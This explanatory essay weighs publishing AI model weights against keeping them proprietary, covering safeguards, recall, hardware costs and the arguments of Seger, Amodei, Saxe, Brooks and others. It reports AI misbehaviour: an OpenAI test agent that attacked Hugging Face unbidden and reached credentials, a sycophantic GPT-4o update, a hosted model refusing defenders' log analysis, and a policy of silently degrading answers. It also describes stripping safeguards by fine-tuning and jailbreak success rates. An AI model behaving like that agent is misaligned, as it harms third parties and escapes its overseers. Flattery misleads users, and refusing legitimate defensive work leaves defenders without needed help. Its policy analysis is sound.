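# Publishing the Weights of AI Models: Responsible Release and How the Risks Compare with Proprietary Models

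## What publishing a model's weights changes

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. If anyone can download them, the model is called open-weight. With the weights and a description of the model's architecture, people can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share copies. The developer of a proprietary, or closed, model keeps the weights private. Customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on the provider's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models this way. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published the weights of many of theirs.

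Some people want developers to withhold the weights of very capable models, others want them to release the weights, and a third group would allow release once the developer has met certain conditions. The mechanics of publication are fairly settled, and most of the disagreement is about its consequences.

The question of whether to publish a model's weights dates from 2019, when OpenAI, citing possible misuse, held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for some months before publishing it. Meta made open weights popular with its Llama models in 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's proprietary o1 on a number of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face on 16 June 2026, according to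 NVIDIA (2026). In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

### Weights, running a model and fine-tuning

Today's language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts them slightly after each error, over billions or trillions of examples. These numbers encode everything the model can do, and there is no separate list of facts or rules that someone could edit line by line.

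A trained model's weights are stored as an ordinary file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 65 gigabytes. A file that size fits on a cheap memory stick.

To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through the layers to compute the output one fragment of text, or token, at a time. Memory is usually the first obstacle, because the weights have to fit into the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs). At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Developers reduce this by rounding the weights. OpenAI stored most of the gpt-oss weights at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Many large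 models also use only some of their weights for each token (5.1 billion of 116.8 billion in the larger gpt-oss model). This reduces calculation but saves little memory, since the next token may require different weights.

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. The first long stage of training gives a model its broad knowledge and costs the most. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who fine-tunes a published model benefits from that earlier training without paying for it. A hospital might adapt the model to its medical notes, or a speaker of a minority language might improve the model's grammar in that language. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists software packages for fine-tuning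 beside the links to the weights.

Further training can change a model's abilities substantially. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and, in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), credits every gain to the later training. By Z.ai's own measurements, the score on ExploitBench, a test of developing working attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. This example shows what a well-equipped laboratory can do with existing weights. Few people who download a model have Z.ai's staff or computers, and an individual could achieve a good deal less.

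### Open weights, open source and the steps between

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". For software, the term means code that anyone may study, change and share under a permissive licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, extended it to AI in 2024. The AI definition requires a developer to release the code for preparing the data, training the model and running it, and enough detail about the data for others to build something similar. Most downloadable models do not meet this definition because their developers publish neither training code nor data. This gap matters much less for misuse than for research into what a model learned from, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

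Licences vary too. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, while Meta attached restrictions to Llama. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, described something of a swap in 2026, when Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0 while the Chinese company Moonshot AI began to require a commercial agreement from businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3 model or fine-tune it for customers. Restrictions like these give the developer a legal claim against an identifiable company that breaks them, but they do little to stop an anonymous user.

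Several arrangements fall between keeping a model in-house and releasing enough for anyone to rebuild it. The table follows Bengio and colleagues' scale, with gated download added.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| App | Use the model inside the developer's product | Filters, monitoring, accounts, the model itself | Midjourney v7 |
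| API | Build the model into their own software | The same | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model without holding its weights | The same, plus a view of the training examples | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Gated download | Run and modify the model, if approved | The choice of recipients and the terms they accept | Vetted testers before a full release |
| Open weights | Run, modify and share the model | Licence terms and future versions | DeepSeek R1 |
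| Weights, code and data | Also study and repeat the training | The same, or less | BLOOM, from the BigScience project |

The biggest change in the table is from API access to downloadable weights. In the rows up to and including API access, every request passes through computers that the developer runs or hires. Once people can download the weights, even a gated release depends on the recipients' good conduct, and a single copy passed on to the public makes the gate pointless.

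### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers of proprietary models use several layers of protection. The innermost is refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so gpt-oss still refuses some requests when a person runs it at home. But further fine-tuning can remove this protection. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards, and conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Gaps in a model's knowledge also remain after it is downloaded. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI tried to do with hazardous biology for gpt-oss, a later user has to supply the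 missing knowledge, which is harder than removing refusals.

Classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the ones they flag as dangerous. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, and honest businesses may welcome it, but whoever runs the model decides whether to run the classifier too. Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable.

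A provider that hosts a model can monitor an account's history for patterns that no single request would reveal. When someone runs a model on their own hardware, the developer never receives the prompts and can't monitor them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this privacy as both a benefit and a risk of running models locally, because it protects users' sensitive data but also hides malicious plans.

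Some providers also check who their customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). A provider that knows its account holders can slow them down, cut them off or report them. A banned user may return under another name, but that takes time and risks discovery. People who download public weights don't need an account with the developer, so the developer can't ban them.

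Publishing the weights also makes flaws harder to fix. If the provider of a proprietary model learns of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards), it can change the model or the classifier, and every customer gets the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. If the developer withdraws the model as a last resort, people who have already downloaded it can keep using it.

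After publication, the remaining protections are those built into the weights, which last until someone tampers with them, and those that the people running the model choose to add. The added protections matter because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can filter requests and close accounts much as OpenAI does. OpenAI also expects some businesses that use gpt-oss to add safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. Download sites can help by removing models that break their rules, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined attacker can get around these measures by finding another copy of the model or another host.

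A proprietary developer keeps its advantages only while the weights stay secret. Thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model just as they could from a published one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### A release that the developer cannot recall

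In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had noticed the problem, and late that night it quickly reduced it by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

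OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss, which it released a little over three months later. Casper and colleagues draw the same contrast and report that the larger model is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If a comparable fault had turned up, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they had already downloaded. OpenAI acknowledged at the release that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access if attackers modified the models. Axios reports that Z.ai made a similar admission about GLM-5.3.

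The comparison is limited because most users would want to get rid of excessive flattery, and someone running a flattering open-weight model can replace it. Being able to recall a model matters most when the user wants the fault, such as an unexpected skill at planning attacks.

OpenAI discovered the problem through real use, after launch. The model had done well in formal tests and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A proprietary developer can recover from some mistakes of this kind, because it can monitor the model in use and withdraw it if necessary. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so testing before release has to catch any fault the developer would later want to undo.

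A provider can change or retire a proprietary model while customers depend on it, sometimes without notice. Because a downloaded copy does not change, a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment with the same model two years later may have good reason to prefer it.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Publishing a model's weights makes the model available to everyone, but not everyone can use it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, which starts with release but also depends on money, hardware and skill.

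GLM-5.3 has roughly 750 billion weights. According to *GLM-5.3*, a deployment guide for the widely used model-running program vLLM, the standard version stores most weights at 8 bits and fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Together these have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. Inputs of the maximum length, about a million tokens, need eight of the newer B200 chips, and the 16-bit version needs several servers. Solaiman and colleagues priced an H200 at about $32,000 in early 2025, so eight cost about $256,000, not including the rest of the server. Few individuals can afford that, but in 2026 cloud companies rented out eight H200s for around $35 an hour, or about $280 for an eight-hour day.

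Larger models are harder for people to run themselves. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights. The model uses only about 104 billion at a time, but the hardware still has to hold them all. Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more processors for production use. Northflank and Dugan's employer, DigitalOcean, both rent out computers, so they have a reason to stress how hard it is to run such a model at home. A cluster that serves thousands of customers is also more than one person needs for an experiment, and Moonshot has published no minimum.

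Other people soon lower these requirements by publishing compressed versions of a model, usually with some loss of quality. An early count on the *GLM-5.3* page showed 37 compressed versions and 410,074 downloads in a month, although one user or automated system can account for many downloads. People without suitable hardware can pay a hosting company per request, as they would for a proprietary model, but the host can then monitor them. To run the model outside a host's rules, users need capable staff and either their own machines or the money to rent them. Universities and security companies have these resources, but so do states and well-funded criminals.

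## The case for withholding the most capable weights

People who want developers to withhold weights mostly accept that open models do a lot of good, but they worry about a small number of very capable ones. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out this view at length a few months after Meta published Llama 2. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have since made parts of the same case about existing models. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises.

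1. Some models can materially help people cause mass harm. Seger and colleagues had in mind biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. One scale they cite counts a harm as extreme if it kills tens of thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2023 they thought that existing models arguably fell short of this, but they advised developers to assume that the next generation might not. Three years later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software without human help, as Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview can.

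2. Publishing the weights removes the controls that limit this harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026 that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or to monitor their use. Seger and colleagues add that users can train in dangerous skills that the developer never saw, so a model that behaved safely in the developer's tests may not stay safe.

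3. Nobody can undo the publication. Seger and colleagues point out that even harmless users may refuse a corrected version, because safety updates often take away an ability they value (the paper's example is making nude art with an image generator).

4. One capable attacker may be enough. Serving a model to thousands of customers takes a lot of computing power, but Seger and colleagues note that an attacker might need only a few answers, for instance to find a single critical flaw in a piece of infrastructure.

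5. Therefore, above some level of ability, developers should keep weights private, at least until defences are ready. In Seger and colleagues' words, such models "should not be open-sourced, at least not initially".

The premise about a single attacker matters because so many people can download a model. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million would attempt mass murder with a model's help and succeed. With 10,000 users, the chance of at least one such attack is about 1%. With a million users, it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. On this reasoning, the risk can be high even if almost everyone who downloads a model is harmless. But the same arithmetic applies to a proprietary model with a million customers, unless its safeguards stop the attacker. The argument for withholding weights therefore also depends on proprietary safeguards working reasonably well.

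The evidence for the premise about mass harm is uneven. Fasano and colleagues' findings concern hacking, and a model that can break into software cannot necessarily help anyone kill thousands of people. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities, has also tested models on simulated intelligence work and weapons development. The open-weight models did worse than the best proprietary ones, but the team often still found their abilities concerning.

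### Time for defences to catch up

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August 2026 that open-weight models only months behind the frontier in hacking were already available, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it. Z.ai was still holding back that model's weights at the time. Brockman was making a forecast, and his company sells defences against the danger he described. He wrote that OpenAI is training models to write extremely secure code, and the company had already begun to restrict its own models' hacking abilities to vetted defenders.

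Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. The essay is mainly about the speed of development, but its reasoning is also relevant to publication. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

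An accident like that can happen without a malicious user. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are ready, or obliged, to withhold it if they notice a problem. A developer that has already published the weights can no longer withhold the model.

### Why the experience of open-source software may not apply

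Publishing a program's source code helps both attackers and defenders, but Seger and colleagues accept that it has usually helped defenders more. To explain why AI might differ, they use a framework from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. In this framework, which side benefits more depends on whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge without publication, how well each can use it, how many more people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread.

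It makes sense to publish an ordinary software bug because attackers could probably have found it anyway, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Faults in an AI model are harder to repair. Researchers understand little of how these models work internally, so they may not be able to locate the cause, and their repairs tend to be partial. Open weights can also expose faults in other companies' models. Seger and colleagues describe jailbreaks that researchers developed on open models and that then worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. They tentatively conclude that publishing a very capable model is likely to favour attackers, but they expect the balance to vary by model and use.

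The framework's results can differ greatly between hacking and biology. When a model finds flaws in ordinary software, patching that software fixes them. Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit people who secure systems. Under the framework, publishing a hacking model therefore looks better than Seger and colleagues' general conclusion suggests.

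Defenders are in a much worse position in biology. Amodei's July statement says a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He writes that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid vaccines. He presents the threat as a concern to be tested and does not claim that any current model can do this. If he is right, "until defences are ready" could mean waiting a few months for hacking and many years for biology.

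### A permanent bar, a delay or a threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to a permanent bar, at least for their own products. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts their lasting restrictions on the models most capable of hacking with Z.ai's temporary one. But these restrictions are company practice, and neither Seger and colleagues nor Amodei argues that every developer should keep such weights private permanently.

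Seger and colleagues favour a delay that ends when conditions change. They expect some models to become safe to publish as society grows more resilient and safety methods improve. Z.ai's delay was fixed at two weeks. Axios reported that during that time the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened its protections. A fixed delay is easier to plan around, but it can end before the defenders have finished their work.

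Other proposals would apply only to models above a capability threshold. In the July statement, Amodei asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomes industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He would use the tests to determine whether open models carry more risk. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reported a White House plan to bring open-weight models into its AI framework once they match Mythos at hacking.

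Developers could withhold every model above a fixed danger threshold, or only the most capable models at the time. Seger and colleagues deliberately write about "highly capable" models, because a model can be dangerous even when better ones exist. If developers withheld only the best models, each dangerous model would become publishable as soon as something overtook it. With a fixed threshold, however, more and more ordinary models will cross it as they improve, and unless defences improve too, the exemption for weaker models will cover less and less of what people want to use.

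People who argue for withholding the most capable weights still see value in releasing those of less capable models. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing power to run it. He agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. OpenAI publishes weaker models itself. When it released gpt-oss, Brockman described an open model as "complementary" to the company's other products, according to Fortune (2025).

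Seger and colleagues list outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI among the benefits of openness. For the most dangerous models, they would pursue these benefits in other ways, such as letting trusted auditors download the models and rewarding people who report safety problems, though they admit that these substitutes have shortcomings. Seger, who has since moved to the Tony Blair Institute, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, the news site Newsroom America reports in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Giving a few approved auditors access would do little to prevent that concentration.

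### If another developer publishes anyway

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3. A columnist for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The columnist wants governments to prepare, mainly by tightening cybersecurity, for a world in which everyone has a model of that class on a desktop computer. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework partly supports this objection, because publication helps attackers less if they would soon have had the ability anyway.

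One reply is that even a few months' head start is worth having. Fasano and colleagues expected other developers to catch up, and they present the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start in which defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the recent lag at four to seven months. The value of that time depends on how quickly the software's owners fix the vulnerabilities.

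The number of possible publishers is also small. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford to train a frontier model. While that holds, each developer's decision to withhold weights makes a difference. But this advantage fades quickly as costs fall. By their figures, training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally capable model was theoretically available for $450,000.

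Restraint might also spread from one company to another. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 was, to the researcher's knowledge, the first that a Chinese lab had publicly justified on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). This is modest support, since Z.ai later published the weights.

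Amodei accepts in his July statement that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China's interests too. He also wants tighter controls on the sale of powerful chips to China, partly to hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law.

The objection is therefore strongest against a company that acts alone in withholding weights and expects the effect to last. For hacking, a lone company can still gain useful time. But if a defence against a new biological virus takes years, a lead of four to seven months covers only a small part of that period, and the benefit of withholding depends almost entirely on whether other developers do the same.

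### The commercial interest in keeping weights private

Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and a free model of similar quality threatens that income. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has described a possible market worth $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the AI industry should police itself at all, so he would object even if Amodei's concern were genuine.

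Amodei has answered the narrower charge of protectionism. In July American officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he said he had "never advocated" banning open-weight models. In his statement he added that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition while doing nothing about misuse, since legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing the models. The tests he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's models, which counts in his favour, although a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small one.

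In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, proposes a more expensive proof of sincerity. He asks Amodei to call for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold expects this to slow development, and it would certainly cost Anthropic a great deal. But it would also make each new model's hacking skills available to everyone on the day of release, which withholding weights is meant to prevent. The proposal exempts internal models, so companies might respond by keeping their strongest ones to themselves.

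Supporters of open weights have money at stake too. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter defending open weights that Microsoft organised in July and 235 companies signed. One signatory, Nvidia, sells the chips that many open models run on. OpenAI signed later, at most a few weeks before Brockman's warning about GLM-5.3. In a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) reproduces from court evidence, Sam Altman proposed publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

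These interests are a reason to check the companies' factual claims, particularly about their own safeguards, but they do not show that the premises are false. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, agree with two of the premises, that developers cannot recall published weights and that users can get around the safeguards built into them. They also credit open models with enabling breakthrough research and reject a simple choice between open and closed.

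## The case for open release and the argument that proprietary models are comparably risky

Supporters of open release object that the case for withholding weights treats proprietary models as a safe alternative. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that 235 companies signed, says closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a think-tank commentary, likewise calls open-weight systems "not inherently less secure" than closed ones.

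Proponents of open release note that companies already rent very capable models to the public, and that some customers misuse them. Keeping the weights private lets a few companies decide who may use a technology that everyone may come to depend on, and it may not keep the technology scarce for long. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot are mostly beyond the US government's reach, and that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. Security teams, researchers and small companies also need models they can inspect, adapt and run without asking permission. On this view, governments should allow publication by default and restrict a model only on good evidence that it will do more harm than good.

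The Microsoft letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### What follows from the risks of proprietary models

There is decent evidence that people can misuse proprietary models for the same harms as open models, and that proprietary models also have risks of their own. It does not follow that publishing a similar model adds little risk, though people often combine all three claims into one argument.

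People can misuse models despite safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The novices did the tasks on computers, so the result does not show that they could have made anything in a laboratory.

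The risk that publication adds is the harm with the weights published minus the harm without. The claim that proprietary models are also risky concerns only the harm without publication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want a model's help with an attack and that 600 of them have the skill and hardware to get it from published weights, including everyone who could get help before publication.

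| Situation before publication | Attackers who already get help | Attackers who get help afterwards | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary safeguards stop most attackers | 100 | 600 | 500 |
| Proprietary safeguards stop few attackers | 550 | 600 | 50 |
| A similar open-weight model is already available | 600 | 600 | 0 |

Proprietary models are risky in every row, yet publication adds anything from nothing to 500 attackers.

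To show that proprietary safeguards are weak in practice, supporters of openness need evidence that most serious attackers can get reliable help from proprietary models, at a cost and a risk of discovery they will accept. Examples of successful jailbreaks are not enough. Some results suggest the opposite. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models, though Anthropic sells Claude and chose the tests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 models responded to dangerous biology requests. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, and no open-weight model refused nearly as many.

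The inference is sound when a similar open-weight model is already available. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) makes roughly this argument about restricting Anthropic's Mythos. The argument needs evidence that the earlier model is as good at the harmful task and that attackers can run it. Because it depends on an existing open model, it cannot justify the first open release at a new level of ability. If every developer publishes a model slightly better than the last open one, each can truthfully say that it added little, even though the total increase is large.

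Publishing a model's weights may be worthwhile even if it increases misuse, provided that it also reduces the risks of proprietary models. Publication directly addresses loss of access, because a hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it after the provider withdraws it. Hidden failures are harder to address, because inspecting GLM-5.3 does not reveal faults in ChatGPT. Customers can switch to a model they can examine, but only if it is good enough for their purpose.

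### Why attackers may prefer open weights

Joshua Saxe makes one of the more detailed cases for spreading AI's hacking abilities widely. According to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he has worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency, built Meta's team for testing models' hacking abilities, and recently co-founded the company Abundant Security. He presumably stands to gain if organisations spend more on defence.

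In *Restrictive AI cyber policy ... makes us way less safe*, Saxe (2026) gives several reasons why AI might favour defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers and have far more GPUs. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Defenders are losing now, and skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so attackers have less to gain from new tools. So far, he writes, AI has mostly improved existing tactics such as reconnaissance and tricking people into giving up access.

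Saxe's first recommendation is to make the best hacking capabilities widely available in *closed* models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on services where dedicated teams watch for and block them. If he is right, monitoring deters some attackers from using proprietary models, which weakens the claim that open and proprietary models are comparably risky.

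Saxe explained the deterrent in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. An attacker who used a proprietary model had to keep opening fake accounts and coax the model into helping. Even if that worked, the provider's logs could later expose the attacker's methods and targets. He thought this deterrent had held attackers back for about nine months while AI agents improved quickly. With GLM-5.2, they could run a capable agent privately on eight H200 GPUs "in a warehouse somewhere". If he is right, the situation before GLM-5.2 was closer to the table's row with strong safeguards, and publishing that model added a good deal of risk.

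He still wants American laboratories to publish stronger models, mainly because of supply-chain risk. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of the AI computation in liberal democracies runs on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, and that these models execute commands on production servers. He accepts that stronger American open models would give attackers "more capability in the shadows", but thinks the Chinese supply-chain risk is much greater. He gives no estimate of either risk. His argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish good models, and on American models winning users from the Chinese ones.

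Saxe presented his evidence that "the sky is not falling" on 1 July, 15 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If monitoring had restrained attackers before that release, the earlier calm is weak evidence of what they will do without monitoring. By September he was less reassuring. He told ChinaTalk that policymakers should consider a future in which nothing changes, one in which crime gets somewhat worse and one in which attackers suddenly have armies of agents, and he gave each a probability of about one third.

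He still thought AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, and mentioned a Google team that had found and fixed thousands of bugs, in Chrome as far as he recalled. Large companies can do this far more easily than a regional hospital network where one or two people handle all the computing. In Anthropic's reply to the Microsoft letter, Amodei disputes the general claim, writing that broad access might just as well help attackers more than defenders.

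### The Hugging Face attack

*When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) treats a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open models, as a clear example of openness helping security. The attacker was an OpenAI agent that the company's researchers were testing, and they had not intended the attack. The agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and got into some datasets and credentials. When Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the attack logs, the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face then used the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it also did not have to send sensitive logs and credentials to another company.

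Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and makes it safer. He would still have models refuse clearly criminal requests, but thinks that, as with a hammer, using the tool responsibly matters more than trying to make it safe. He also accuses proprietary developers of stoking fear to win rules that hinder their competitors.

The incident is good evidence that badly aimed safeguards can hurt defenders and that a local model can be valuable in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence for publishing every capable model. A proprietary provider could fix the same problem by approving security teams in advance for a version with fewer refusals. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that the systems best able to defend against such an attack are unreleased or restricted to organisations with advance approval, and concludes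 that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence. This is a fair objection to slow vetting. But GLM-5.2 is equally available to attackers, and one successful defence cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

### Concentrated power and the burden of proof

Elizabeth Seger argues that openness prevents a mass concentration of power, and this argument does not depend on who gains the advantage in cybersecurity. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that she also sees a case for treating the technology as a public good.

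*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) gives an example of that power. Anthropic had a policy under which it could silently make its product's answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to set it. A customer who sees only a model's answers would struggle to detect such a change, and someone who runs a downloaded copy does not face the problem.

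Governments can interrupt access too. Saxe told ChinaTalk that the US government temporarily blocked the release of Mythos and GPT-5.6 because of their hacking abilities. Depending on a service that others control may be riskier for people living under authoritarian governments. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, calls open models "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism". This overstates the case, since activists opposed such governments long before language models existed.

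Publishing a few models would only partly solve the problem of concentration. Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, which signed the Microsoft letter, rejects "openness at all costs". He wants public and philanthropic money to pay for a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, though he accepts that this funding would not match the largest companies' budgets. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, agrees that a variety of models could reduce concentrated power and keep people from all thinking the same way, but he thinks commercial interests drive much of the debate.

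In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Brooks (2025) turns the concern about power into a rule for policymakers. Ben Brooks studies AI regulation at Harvard and used to run public policy at Stability AI, which publishes the image model Stable Diffusion. He noticed that OpenAI and Meta were both settling on keeping their frontier models closed and releasing only less advanced models openly. He fears that if this gap became permanent, it would lead to a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of companies.

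Brooks admits that an open model is easier to misuse than its closed equivalent, all else equal, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's access restrictions and filters measurably lower risk. His argument is about how much evidence should justify a restriction. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. In judging that risk, he would consider the likelihood and severity of harm and how much confidence the estimates deserve. Other people can stop an attack at later stages, for instance by patching software or controlling the ingredients of weapons.

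He also argues that seemingly neutral rules burden open developers more. For example, a law might make developers liable when a stranger misuses or modifies their model, but a developer who has published the weights has no practical way to comply. Exemptions for cheap or small models stop helping once open models exceed the limit.

Brooks's factual case has held up less well than his rule. In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". A year later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on software. Under his own standard, Brooks could accept a restriction on such a model if the evidence were good enough and no milder measure would work. He would also support requiring outside evaluations before release, as would many people who favour conditional release.

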